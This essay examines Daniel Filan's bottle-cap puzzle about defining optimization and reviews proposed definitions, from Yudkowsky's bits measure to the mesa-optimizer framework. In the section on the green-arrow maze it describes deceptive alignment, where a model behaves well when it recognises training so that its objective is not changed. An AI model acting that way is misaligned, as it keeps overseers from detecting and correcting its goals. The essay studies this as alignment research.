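# "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers": Daniel Filan's puzzle about defining optimization

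## What is the bottle cap problem, and which definitions of optimization does it challenge?

A bottle holds water far more reliably with its cap screwed on than without it, but it seems wrong to say that the cap is optimizing for the water to stay inside. The bottle cap problem is the difficulty of defining optimization in a way that excludes the cap but includes genuine optimizers.

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers", a short post published on his blog and the forum LessWrong on 31 August 2018. He credited the bottle cap example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who came up with it in conversation with him. Alex Flint tested his own definition against Filan's cases in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is, still list the capped bottle among their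 difficult cases in *Defining optimization*. According to them, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel that they know one when they see it.

Discussions of optimization usually start with an objective function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. A delivery company might score its routes by total driving time, with shorter times scoring better. Everyone would call a program that compares thousands of routes and returns the quickest one it finds an optimizer. It is less clear whether something is an optimizer when nobody designed it as one but its effects happen to score well on some objective.

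### Why Filan wanted a definition

Filan was worried about people writing code that contains an optimizer without realizing it. His example was deep reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a neural network by rewarding it for good results. The training process searches for a controller, a network that takes in an observation and returns an action, and favors controllers that earn high reward. The engineers know that this search is optimization, but they may not know how the resulting controller chooses its actions. It might be running its own optimization, picking actions that score well on some metric that has so far tracked the reward closely.

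As long as the metric and the reward agree, the engineers see good behavior and have no reason to look further. If the two diverge after deployment, the controller keeps choosing actions by the metric, and it may cause outcomes the engineers never wanted.

Filan hoped for a definition of an optimizer that an engineer could check against a program's source code. One reason was caution, since an engineer who has to run a program to find out whether it is an optimizer has already taken the risk that the definition was supposed to help avoid. His other reason concerned a popular definition, which says that an optimizer is a system whose behavior one can't usefully predict mechanically, but can predict by assuming that it does nearly as well as possible on some objective. Filan pointed out that this definition fails for anyone who has the source code, because that person can compute the behavior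 mechanically. The program would therefore stop counting as an optimizer once someone inspected it, which is when the question matters.

### The baseline definition

Filan's main target was another natural definition of optimization, under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or doing some random thing instead. We can call this the baseline definition, since it compares what happened with a baseline. Filan later restated it in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* as a yes-or-no test: a system is optimizing for a goal if and only if the goal does better than it would with the system missing or "randomly scrambled".

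This kind of definition is appealing because one can apply it with only an objective and a counterfactual, without examining the system's internals or settling whether it has anything like intentions.

Filan named two people whose definitions are of this type, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, supplied the better-known version, which comes with a unit of measurement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, began with a preference ordering, that is, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Take the outcome that actually came about. Count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and see how small a share of the whole space they make up. The smaller the share, the more optimization. In bits:

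bits = log₂ (number of all possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes gives log₂(8 ÷ 2), or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits corresponds to hitting a target of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky noted in the earlier post *Optimization* (2008). If there are too many outcomes to count, one measures the sizes of the two regions instead. The result depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, not on how much better one is than the next.

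The formula assigns a number to an outcome but does not identify which object is responsible for it. Yudkowsky explained the number as how surprising the outcome would be if one assumed there were no optimization processes at all. The LessWrong wiki's summary, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, explains it slightly differently, as how improbable success would be if the process in question were absent. This change makes it possible to attribute the difference in probability to a particular object, but it also allows a bottle cap to count as an optimizer.

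### Ten parcels of water

We can illustrate the problem with numbers, though Filan gave none. If we divide the water in a bottle into ten parcels, each either inside or outside the bottle, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. We rank these by how many parcels are inside, and assume that without a cap they are all equally likely.

With the cap screwed on, all ten parcels stay in the bottle. Only one arrangement is that good, so the outcome scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. If a faulty cap let one parcel escape, the outcome would score log₂(1,024 ÷ 11), or about 6.5 bits, because eleven arrangements have nine or more parcels inside. An open bottle that ended up half full would score about 0.7 bits. The cap therefore makes a difference of many bits, and the baseline definition counts those bits as the cap's own optimization, even though the cap only stays in place.

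The capped bottle's score of 10 bits depends partly on the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) makes that assumption explicit by writing the baseline as a default probability distribution, which represents one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The optimization power of an outcome is then −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least that well. When every outcome is equally likely by default, this gives the same answer as Yudkowsky's count. Otherwise, the answer can be very different. For example, if the open bottle stands on a quiet shelf for an hour and each parcel has a 99% chance of staying put, the chance that all ten stay is about 90%. The capped bottle then scores roughly 0.15 bits instead of 10, even though the cap and the water are the same in both cases.

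A commenter on the 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default distribution was basically "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To build that into the default, one must already know how hard things are, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal. Also, a measure based only on a ranking can't show that an outcome was almost as good as the best one. A utility function does carry that information, but it has no fixed zero point or unit, so a measure that changes when one rescales the function is suspect. mattmacdermott tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, and found that adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability could make the measured optimization arbitrarily low.

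The bottle cap is still a counterexample to the baseline definition, however. Choosing a different default changes how many bits of optimization the cap gets, but it gets some as long as the water is more likely to stay in with the cap than without it.

### Optimized, or an optimizer?

Filan's own version of the argument uses no numbers. If the lid were missing, or looser, or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over. With the lid on, the water mostly stays in. Under the baseline definition, the lid is therefore an optimizer, which Filan thought was the wrong answer. He wrote that the lid is "just a rigid object designed by some optimiser", and it was the designer who wanted the water to stay in.

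The problem relies on the difference between being an optimizer and being the product of one, which Yudkowsky had already illustrated with a car in *Optimization* (2008). He observed that only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would give you a car. The Corolla is *optimized* because a human designer had to hit that tiny target, even though it is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. A bottle cap is optimized in the same sense, because most lumps of plastic of the same weight would not seal a bottle, and somebody had to find a shape that does.

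The second part of Yudkowsky's definition bears directly on the cap. Even if something scores highly in bits, we should call it an optimizer only if describing its goals helps to predict what happens, and only if no better description makes the goals unnecessary. Yudkowsky remarked that if a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, without saying that it *wants* to come up heads. In a game against the chess computer Deep Blue, however, it is much easier to predict that the machine will win than to predict its moves, so knowing its goal helps you predict something you couldn't easily have worked out from the mechanism.

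Filan conceded the point. The cap has a short mechanical description, as a rigid object of a certain shape, and that description explains the dry table better than any explanation based on goals. The cap is therefore not an optimizer by Yudkowsky's full definition, and Filan admitted that the example was not "incredibly compelling". It is a counterexample only to the baseline comparison used on its own.

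Filan was still uneasy about the exemption. He thought that a system could surely fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and still be an optimizer. For example, a chess program might search through possible moves but have a dozen odd bugs. Someone who assumed it plays to win would predict its moves badly, while someone who used its code could predict them perfectly. If a system is an optimizer only when its goal is the better basis for prediction, this program isn't one, even though it spends all its time comparing moves and choosing the one with the highest score.

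Yudkowsky acknowledged that his rule was more an epistemic criterion than a physical one. He accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human being as having goals, because it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine. That result is sensible for someone who wants to know when talk of goals is useful, but it makes the rule nearly unusable for Filan's purpose, which was to inspect a controller before anyone ran it. The more thoroughly an engineer understood the controller's code, the less reason there would be under the rule to call it an optimizer, so the exemption that excludes the harmless bottle cap could also exclude a dangerous controller.

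The same complaint came up five years later in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One commenter found it strange that an optimization algorithm should stop being one when you write it yourself, merely because you know where it will land. Another replied that this misread the measure, which is based on the surprise of someone who assumes there is no optimizer. Learning how the optimizer works does not reduce that surprise. The reply seems right about the bits, but it does not help with the rule about better descriptions, which is what excludes the bottle cap and does depend on what the observer knows.

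### Oesterheld's version

The cap causes more trouble for Oesterheld's definition. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) wanted to state the ethical view that one should satisfy preferences in purely physical terms. For simplicity, he used a cellular automaton as his world, which is a set of cells that change state in discrete steps according to a fixed rule. Nothing in such a world is labelled as an agent, so he needed a way to determine what an arbitrary structure, meaning a particular pattern of states over some group of cells, prefers.

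His answer uses Bayes' theorem. Treat a utility function *u*, which scores whole histories of the world, as a hypothesis about the structure's goal. The probability of the hypothesis is

P(*u* | structure) = P(structure | *u*) × P(*u*) ÷ P(structure)

Here P(structure | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize *u* would have picked this structure. P(*u*) is a prior that favors simple goals over contrived ones. The first probability is higher if the structure serves *u* well, but lower if many other structures would serve *u* equally well, because the chooser might have picked any of them. Oesterheld's example is entropy, a measure of disorder, which rises almost everywhere whether or not a given object is present, so its rise isn't evidence that the object prefers disorder.

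We can apply this to the cap, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 different structures could occupy the neck of the bottle and that 4 of them would seal it. We consider only two hypotheses. Either the goal is to keep the water in (prior 1%), or there is no goal and all the structures are equally likely (prior 99%). Given the goal, the chance of picking this particular cap is 1 in 4. Without it, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The probability that the cap's goal is to keep the water in is then about 72%. If 500 of the structures would have sealed the bottle, it falls to about 2%. So the cap counts as having a goal because good caps are rare among the structures that could have been there.

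The formula has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's exemption. The prior penalizes complicated *goals*, but it doesn't account for whether the object has a simple mechanical explanation. Oesterheld deliberately equated the statement that *u* is the goal of the structure with the statement that maximizing *u* was the goal of an entity that chose the structure. He did so because he thought there were no "true intentions" to discover in a purely physical world, and the second statement at least describes a process that could have generated the data. But Filan's verdict on the cap keeps the two statements apart, attributing the goal of keeping the water in to the designer rather than to the cap.

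Filan still needed a counterexample to Yudkowsky's definition that wasn't exempt for having a short mechanical description, so he used his own liver.

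## Can a definition based on a system's effects be repaired?

Filan chose his liver because it is complex and hard to describe. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. His liver therefore passes the baseline test when the objective is his bank balance.

The liver is also close to the best possible liver for this objective. Filan pointed out that, given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. Someone could therefore guess some of its behavior by assuming it does whatever is best for his bank balance. For example, they would correctly guess that it doesn't let poisons build up in his blood, which would make him too ill to work.

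Yudkowsky's definition excludes the bottle cap because the cap has a short mechanical description, but it doesn't exclude the liver on the same grounds. A mechanical description of a liver would have to cover an enormous number of chemical reactions, whereas "it maximizes Filan's bank balance" takes a few words. Filan still thought it was wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. He preferred to list its functions, such as clearing toxins, making proteins and supplying chemicals for digestion, even though he considered this less precise. One commenter didn't see why it was less precise. Filan may have meant that the list leaves out how much of each protein the liver makes and when, while working out what would maximize his bank balance would in principle determine every such detail.

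A defender of Yudkowsky's rule could object that the short description is short only because it leaves out the physiology. Nobody could work out from the bank balance alone that a liver makes bile. The liver is a stronger counterexample than the cap, but it isn't conclusive.

Filan explained the link between his liver and his income in two ways. The liver was produced by evolution, which was "sort of" an optimization process for agents that reproduce a lot, which has a lot to do with his having money. The liver also "sort of" optimizes some aspects of his digestion, and he has to digest food to earn anything. So Filan allowed that his liver might be optimizing something. The baseline definition wrongly counts the bottle cap as an optimizer, but its mistake about the liver is to give it the wrong objective.

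### Products of optimizers

Commenters on Filan's post suggested several ways to repair the definition. One pointed out that the cap and the liver are both products of powerful optimizers with relevant aims. This commenter kept the baseline test but drew a different conclusion from it. If an objective is achieved much better because a system exists, the system is *downstream from* an optimizer of that objective. This gives the right answer for the cap, whose designer wanted the water to stay in. It is also close to Oesterheld's formula for inferring what a chooser wanted from how well the chosen object serves different goals.

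Filan agreed that the origin of the two examples mattered, but he thought the new definition still gave wrong answers. Holiday Inns would not exist without the Earth's crust, so under it the crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Likewise, his liver would be downstream from an optimizer of his income.

The response was that a system must also be causally downstream from the optimizer. This requirement rules out the crust, which formed billions of years before anyone built a hotel. Whether it rules out the liver is less clear, because Filan presumably wants money, and his liver is causally downstream from him through what he eats and drinks.

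This repair would leave Filan's question open even if it worked perfectly, because it uses the word "optimizer" without defining it. An engineer inspecting a trained controller already knows an optimizer produced it, and wants to know whether the controller is an optimizer too. Filan suggested looking for a definition that involves natural subgoals, because a subgoal is "really a computational notion" and might lead to a more computational account of optimization.

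### Health or income?

Another suggestion was that the definition needs to account for mediation. The liver affects Filan's bank balance only through his health, so it makes more sense to call it a health optimizer. We can support this by imagining the same liver in a man who spends more than he earns. By keeping him alive, it lowers his bank balance every month, so the baseline definition would count it as optimizing for debt, even though its effect on health is the same in both men.

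The commenter saw that this reasoning could go too far. The liver affects health only through the composition of the blood, and the blood only through particular chemical reactions. If we always prefer the nearer effect, we end up saying that everything maximizes its own exact physical effects. Researchers in agent foundations list this among their difficult cases in *Defining optimization* as the problem of trivial optimization targets, where one could argue that whatever a system does is exactly what it was optimizing for. They don't think the problem is serious, but they expect a good definition to clear it up.

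The commenter proposed penalizing complicated objectives, which would stop the slide at some point. Another comment described this in terms of compression, meaning how much an objective shortens the description of what a thing does. On this view, health compresses the liver's behavior better than the bank balance does.

We can illustrate the penalty with invented numbers. Suppose we describe the liver by stating either an objective or its chemistry, then listing whatever behavior that leaves open. For an ordinary person, stating the income objective takes 300 bits and stating the health objective takes 100, and either one leaves 900 bits of behavior to list. Stating the chemistry takes 1,500 bits but leaves only 200. The totals are 1,200 bits for income, 1,000 for health and 1,700 for chemistry, so the health description is the shortest. A medical scientist, who already has the concepts,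 might state the chemistry in 200 bits, for a total of 400, which would make the chemical description the shortest for her.

The commenter accepted this result and suggested that we might define the penalty relative to our own ontology, the set of concepts we use to describe the world. The penalty makes income a worse candidate for the liver's objective in both cases, as intended, but the liver's objective now depends on who is describing it. The penalty also doesn't stop the bottle cap from counting as an optimizer, because "keep the water in" is already a short objective. It helps us choose between objectives for something we have already decided is an optimizer.

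### Sensing and acting

One commenter proposed that an optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, have at least two options for affecting that system, and connect its awareness to its options in a way that tends to increase some objective. By this definition, the cap isn't an optimizer, because it senses nothing and has only one thing it can do. The liver isn't optimizing income, because it senses the blood but not the bank account, and the state of the blood is a very poor guide to the state of the account.

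The difficulty is deciding what counts as an "option". The commenter considered bubbles in boiling water, which move towards areas of lower pressure, and concluded that they are optimizers if and only if we say they have the option of moving some other way. The commenter was happy to leave this fuzzy.

The larger problem is that it's unclear what counts as an option. A thermostat seems to have two, because it would have left the heater off if the room had been warmer. But a bubble would also have moved differently under different pressure, and even a bottle cap deforms slightly when pressed and pushes back harder as the pressure increases. If responding differently to different conditions is enough for having options, the cap may qualify after all. If it isn't enough, we need to know what else the thermostat has. The natural answer is that one part of it represents the temperature and another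 part acts on that representation, but a definition that relies on this is no longer based only on the system's effects, because it also depends on how the system works inside.

### A superintelligent bottle cap

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, imagined a superintelligent bottle cap dedicated to staying on its bottle, with manufacturing arms to help it. Humans could not expect to get it off. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. Armstrong concluded that a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of environments, including ones where somebody is working against it.

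Armstrong based this on an idea from *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, a post on how symbols come to refer to things in the world, a subject he returned to in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020). The earlier post considers the philosopher John Searle's argument that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature, and attributes the problem to the poor correlation between the thermostat's internal variables and temperature. Armstrong's comment on the bottle cap applied a similar test by asking whether success holds up across different sets of environments.

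Someone asked in reply how he was counting and weighting the circumstances, and added that boulders outperform individual humans at plenty of tasks under a realistic distribution of circumstances. For example, a boulder in a field will stay in the same place for a century in nearly any weather, which no human will do.

The difference between the two caps can also depend on the weighting. If an ordinary cap stays on in 98% of the situations that bottles are actually in, the superintelligent one can improve on it by at most two percentage points. The difference becomes very large only if we give a lot of weight to situations where someone uses pliers on the cap. Armstrong mentioned antagonistic environments, and giving them extra weight seems reasonable, but then we need a reason to count some threats and not others. A chess computer can beat strong opponents but fails when someone unplugs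 it. We still want to call the chess computer the optimizer, even though a bottle cap works without power. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* also relies on success despite disturbances, so it faces a similar question.

A more recent commenter on LessWrong started from the same weakness of the ordinary cap and drew a different conclusion. The commenter was defending a category broader than optimizers, covering anything capable of making some outcomes more likely. They included the cap and accepted that "in some sense it does want to keep the water in", but they considered its capabilities extremely fragile because it can't put itself back on once someone unscrews it. They thought this must be close to the limit of how little a capability can generalize.

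The commenter found it a little frustrating that the category was so general, but preferred to start with a broad category and then study the differences between the things in it, partly for safety reasons. People might relax because a system "isn't actually an optimizer", when it could still be dangerous if something had optimized it well enough for a dangerous task. That warning is fair, but Filan's distinction is still needed, because somebody who accepts that the cap weakly wants things has to explain how its wanting differs from that of a controller that plans.

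### Are optimizers only in the eye of the observer?

One commenter rejected the search for a definition, claiming that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter compared a bacterium with a bubble in boiling water. The bacterium moves towards sugar, grows, divides and eventually dies, while the bubble moves towards lower pressure, grows, splits and disappears at the surface. Described from the outside, the two are almost the same, yet only the bacterium seems like an agent. The commenter thought this was mostly because we understand bubbles down to the physics and can make more of them whenever we like, and anything we understand and can reproduce that well no longer feels like an agent to us.

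Filan replied with a counterexample, the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm, which chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. Each time, it picks the option with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a margin for uncertainty. Under the formula in *Stochastic Bandits*, an option's margin shrinks as the algorithm tries it more often. Filan could understand a machine running UCB down to the physical level and reproduce it at will, but UCB still seemed to him like an optimization algorithm.

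The commenter, who admitted not knowing the algorithm well, replied that UCB still seemed to involve an agent that follows it, like a chess bot. The commenter concedes a lot with this comparison, because people can also completely understand and copy a chess bot.

UCB can still look like an optimizer to someone who understands how it works, but that doesn't prove that the label describes anything more than our way of looking at the system. Another participant asked whether any concepts exist outside the human mind. People invented the concept of a bridge, but whether a particular structure will carry a truck across a river doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Filan takes a similar view of agency, which he has called "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

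The example of the bacterium and the bubble may even support him. In a later discussion of the pair, a commenter pointed out that some bacteria try different directions and periodically estimate the sugar density. A bubble makes no estimates, and rises because the water around it is denser. The two look alike from the outside, but they work differently, and one could find that difference by examining them.

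### The Go player

All of these repairs try to exclude non-optimizers that pass the baseline test. Filan later realized that some optimizers fail it. He got the idea from Frankfurt cases, thought experiments named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that challenge the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise.

In Filan's version, Alice considers killing Bob, decides to do it, and shoots him. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, because she makes the decision herself. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible.

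In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagined himself playing the board game Go. He is fairly good at it, thinks about what would happen after various moves, and plays the ones that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan vanished, died or started to play really badly, Shin would take over and play even better.

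Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance in his place. Removing Filan then raises his side's chance of winning, so by the baseline definition he isn't optimizing to win. The definition instead makes him an optimizer for losing, because his side's chance of losing is 40% with him and 1% without him. This is clearly wrong, since he is working hard to find winning moves.

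A defender of the baseline definition might replace Filan's moves with random ones and also stop Shin from stepping in. Filan would then pass the test easily, but the definition has no rule for deciding which parts of the surroundings to remove along with the system. Philosophers who define causes by what would have happened without them have a similar problem called preemption, in which a backup would have produced the effect anyway, so the actual cause seems to make no difference.

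One commenter doubted that the example works. If Filan's only goal were for his side to win, he would be failing to optimize for it by playing on instead of letting Shin take over. He might still be optimizing strongly for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun. The commenter would allow only simple goals, so that we can't invent a goal to fit any behavior. They credited this approach to Vanessa, presumably the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

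The commenter admitted that this approach has trouble with agents who are mistaken, as Filan is when he doesn't know that Shin is behind him. Imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. Everyone tells her that pressing it creates nice paintings, and they give her exhaustive evidence, but it actually destroys them. She presses it regularly because she loves paintings. If we look only at the effects, her goal appears to be to destroy paintings.

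The commenter's solution was to judge goals by what the agent believes. Given the woman's evidence, the button was much more likely to create paintings, so pressing it makes sense for someone who likes them. Similarly, Filan believes that if he walked away, nobody would play his moves and his side would lose. By his own beliefs, staying raises his side's chance of winning from zero to 60%.

This gives the right answer, but we now have to know what the agent believes. We could evaluate every agent using one fixed set of prior probabilities, but any agent with different priors would then look silly. Otherwise we have to extract the agent's own beliefs and concepts, which is known as ontology identification and which the commenter considered the core problem. Either way, the definition loses much of its original appeal, which was that we could apply it without settling whether the system has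 anything like a mind.

Judging by beliefs also doesn't settle how to describe a player who *knows* Shin is behind him and plays on anyway. The commenter would say the player's goal is to win by himself. But the player is still comparing moves by how likely they are to win the game, just as he was before he turned around, so it seems natural to say he is still optimizing his moves to win.

If we accept Filan's intuitions, doing better than the baseline is neither sufficient nor necessary for optimization. The cap and the liver do better than the baseline without optimizing for the outcomes in question, and the Go player optimizes for winning without doing better than the baseline. Someone could reject the first conclusion by saying that the cap weakly wants to keep the water in, or the second by saying that the player's real goal is to win by himself.

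## Is an optimizer something that searches internally for good options?

Filan ended his post by suggesting that a better definition should refer to the algorithms a system runs. His example was gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts an answer in whichever direction raises its score. He could tell this was optimization because each step improves the score a bit.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so two systems can behave in the same way when only one of them is an optimizer.

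Hubinger and his co-authors used the bottle cap to explain their definition, citing Filan's post. The cap runs no optimization algorithm, so it isn't an optimizer. Like Yudkowsky's car, it has been optimized. It was *optimized to* keep water in, but it doesn't *optimize for* anything. They thought the same was generally true of neural networks that classify images, which training has optimized to make few errors.

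The definition also matches Filan's judgments in his other cases. His liver doesn't compare options, so it isn't optimizing his bank balance, or even his health. He compares moves when he plays Go, so he is an optimizer regardless of who is standing behind him.

In late 2019, LessWrong users nominated the 2018 posts they had found most useful. The person who nominated Filan's wrote that the bottle cap was a clear example of why one might care about the internals of an optimization algorithm and not just its behavior, and that it had helped motivate this framing in the paper.

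### Two optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for the situation Filan had worried about, in which a controller does its own optimization without the engineers knowing. The *base optimizer* is the training process, usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts a network to score well on a *base objective* such as reward. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The objective it uses in its search is its *mesa-objective*.

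Programmers choose the base objective but don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good results. Like the metric in Filan's example, it can diverge from the base objective in a new environment. A network that isn't an optimizer has no mesa-objective.

A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective it appears to pursue, judging by its behavior. The paper defines this more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a system's objective from its behavior.

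Arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, but it may only be this:

score = 1 if the system does what the bottle cap in fact does, and 0 otherwise

The cap gets a perfect score in every situation, by definition. So would a cracked cap that let all the water out, if we wrote the objective to match it. The objective is trivial because it only restates the cap's behavior, so it can't help anyone predict what the cap will do next. "Risks from Learned Optimization" says a mesa-optimizer is likely to have a more meaningful behavioral objective, since it systematically selects its outputs for one purpose.

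### The exit and the green arrow

Filan interviewed Hubinger about the paper in February 2021 on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research. He wondered why anyone would define optimizers by their internals. He suggested that behavior might be easier to reason about, because gradient descent mostly selects for behavior and researchers could say very little about how neural networks worked internally.

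Hubinger replied with an example. Suppose we train a model on small mazes, with a green arrow marking the exit of each one, and reward it for reaching the exit. We then put it in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. The model may get lost. If it is still good at mazes, it may go to either the exit or the arrow. A model that seeks exits and a model that seeks green arrows do the same thing in training, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them there.

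An engineer who thought of moving the arrow could distinguish the two by their behavior, but this only works for differences that somebody thinks to test. Hubinger also described a worse case, called deceptive alignment, in which the model seeks arrows but recognizes that it is in training and goes to the exit so that training won't change its objective. It would pass the moved-arrow test if it recognized the test as training too.

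Another reason Hubinger preferred a definition based on internals was that he wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. He thought this depends partly on how simple the optimizer's algorithm is. He expected training to favor search because search generalizes well and is a relatively simple procedure that can replace a very complicated set of rules. That argument is hard to make about "anything that looks like an optimizer", since such things may have nothing in common inside.

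The maze example is a good reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't show that we should look for search. A network could reach the green arrow by following a simple rule such as "turn towards green", without considering alternatives, and it would still go wrong in the larger mazes.

### A maximizer that minimizes

Later in the interview, Filan asked what he called "a little bit of a troll question". He imagined being a really bad programmer who writes a program to get through a maze quickly. He sets a variable called "my_utility" to the length of the path, and another called "my_maximizer" to argmin, a function that returns the option with the *lowest* value. The program acts by applying "my_maximizer" to "my_utility".

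Suppose the maze has three routes, with lengths 4, 7 and 9, and the program picks the route of length 4. We could say that it maximizes negative length, since −4 is the highest of −4, −7 and −9. Or we could go by the variable names and say that it maximizes length extremely badly, picking the worst of the three routes. Both descriptions predict the same choice in every maze, so we can't tell which is right by watching the program.

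Hubinger chose negative length. He thought the example showed that inspecting a model requires great care, because a tool that revealed the variable names but not the implementation could badly mislead an engineer.

Filan pressed him, since most real optimizers are imperfect and don't maximize the function they are supposed to. It seemed to Filan that, unless there is a third option, we must either trust the label or say that whatever got optimized was the objective. If we always took the second option, no optimizer could do badly by its own objective, which is the same problem as saying that a bottle cap is perfect at being a bottle cap.

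Hubinger answered that he was just looking for a good description of the mechanism. He claimed that we can ask what a model's mesa-objective is when the model contains a relatively coherent optimization process, but not that every model has a mesa-objective.

Suppose we change the program to keep the longer of any two routes it compares, but a bug makes it stop after the first two routes. It returns 7. Since the code favors longer routes but stops too early, it is natural to say that the program is maximizing length and failing. In Filan's program, every comparison favors the shorter route. We can therefore distinguish a bad maximizer from a good minimizer by looking at the mechanism, without relying on labels.

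However, this requires a somewhat loose reading of "explicitly represented". Filan's program stores the length of each route, but never the negative length, which is supposed to be its objective. To get Hubinger's answer, we have to count the rule for comparing routes as part of how the program represents its objective. That is reasonable for a three-line program, but in a neural network it may be very hard to tell which parts are the score and which are the comparison.

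### Do humans qualify?

The paper's best-known example of a mesa-optimizer is a human. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced brains that pursue other things, which is why some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues contrasted humans with plants, which they thought only follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

Critics of the definition doubted that humans satisfy it, because presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective function for the rest to maximize. Filan raised a similar doubt about himself in the interview. He jumps at loud noises, does what is in his calendar, and cooks when he is hungry, and none of this looks much like searching through all the things he could do with his life.

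Hubinger replied that comparing every possible action before moving would take far too much effort. But people still search at least some of the time, he said, when they weigh long-term strategies, and they may use the results to change the heuristics they otherwise follow. He considered humans to be mesa-optimizers, though "relatively non-central" ones. He didn't know what the human mesa-objective is, and noted that people have long been trying to work out human values.

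His reply deals with the search part of the definition better than the representation part. A person choosing a career plausibly compares several options, but it is much less clear that she compares them by a single objective stored somewhere in her brain. If she doesn't need one, it is hard to see why an AI system would.

### Wrong goals without any search

If the definition is meant to pick out dangerous systems, a more serious problem is that a system might competently pursue the wrong goal without searching at all. One critic gave the example of a small feedforward neural network playing a game where an agent needs keys to open chests. The network passes information through its layers once and does no explicit search, but it learns to go to the nearest key. It therefore acts as if it were maximizing keys, although its designers wanted it to open chests. The critic suggested dropping talk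 of mesa-optimizers and worrying instead about *malign generalization*, where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended objective doesn't.

The paper leaves room for this objection in a footnote, which says that the ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives. It calls this assumption reasonable, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The network that collects keys suggests that search isn't necessary. Search may not be sufficient either, because a system could run a different search for each small decision and have no coherent overall objective.

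Search could still make a wrong goal more dangerous. A network that follows the rule "go to the nearest key" will get stuck if the key is behind an unfamiliar door, whereas a network that searches could find a way through. This is a good reason to look for search, but it treats search as a sign of how capably a system pursues its goal, and a system could have a goal without searching.

### Choosing among options and steering a course

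Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example, thought the paper excluded too much. In his 2019 response, *Selection vs Control*, he argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two very different kinds of process.

A *selection* process tries options and gets feedback on each. A typical example is an algorithm that tests one set of weights for a neural network after another. It can try any option at any time, and only its final answer matters. A *control* process gets just one attempt. Demski's example was a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to decide how to steer. It can't fly ten paths and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

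This helps explain why a baseline for Filan's examples was so hard to find. In a selection process, the options are explicitly given, so we can compare the winner with one chosen at random. A controller takes only one path, so we have to imagine the others it might have taken, and Demski pointed out that there may be no objectively correct way to do this.

He arranged several examples in order of how much they resemble agents:

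| System | How it works | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No meaningful sensors or actuators | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | No |
| Plant | Like a very complex thermostat, with no explicit target | No |
| Guided missile | May use a simple model of the world to track its target, but probably steers by formulas | Probably not |
| Chess program | Controls a game by searching through possible moves | Yes |

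Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, only the chess program is an optimizer. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but he felt that things become agent-like somewhere between bottle caps and the chess program. A guided missile that calculates its course directly doesn't have a goal in the paper's sense, even though it can represent an objective and use a model of the world to achieve it.

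One program could find the value of *x* that minimizes (*x* − 3)² by trying many values and keeping the best. Another could set the derivative, 2(*x* − 3), equal to zero and solve for *x* = 3, without trying any other values. Someone who calls only the first program an optimizer must explain why using a better method to reach the same answer disqualifies the second. If both are optimizers and every optimizer searches, then "search" has to include calculations that never compare options.

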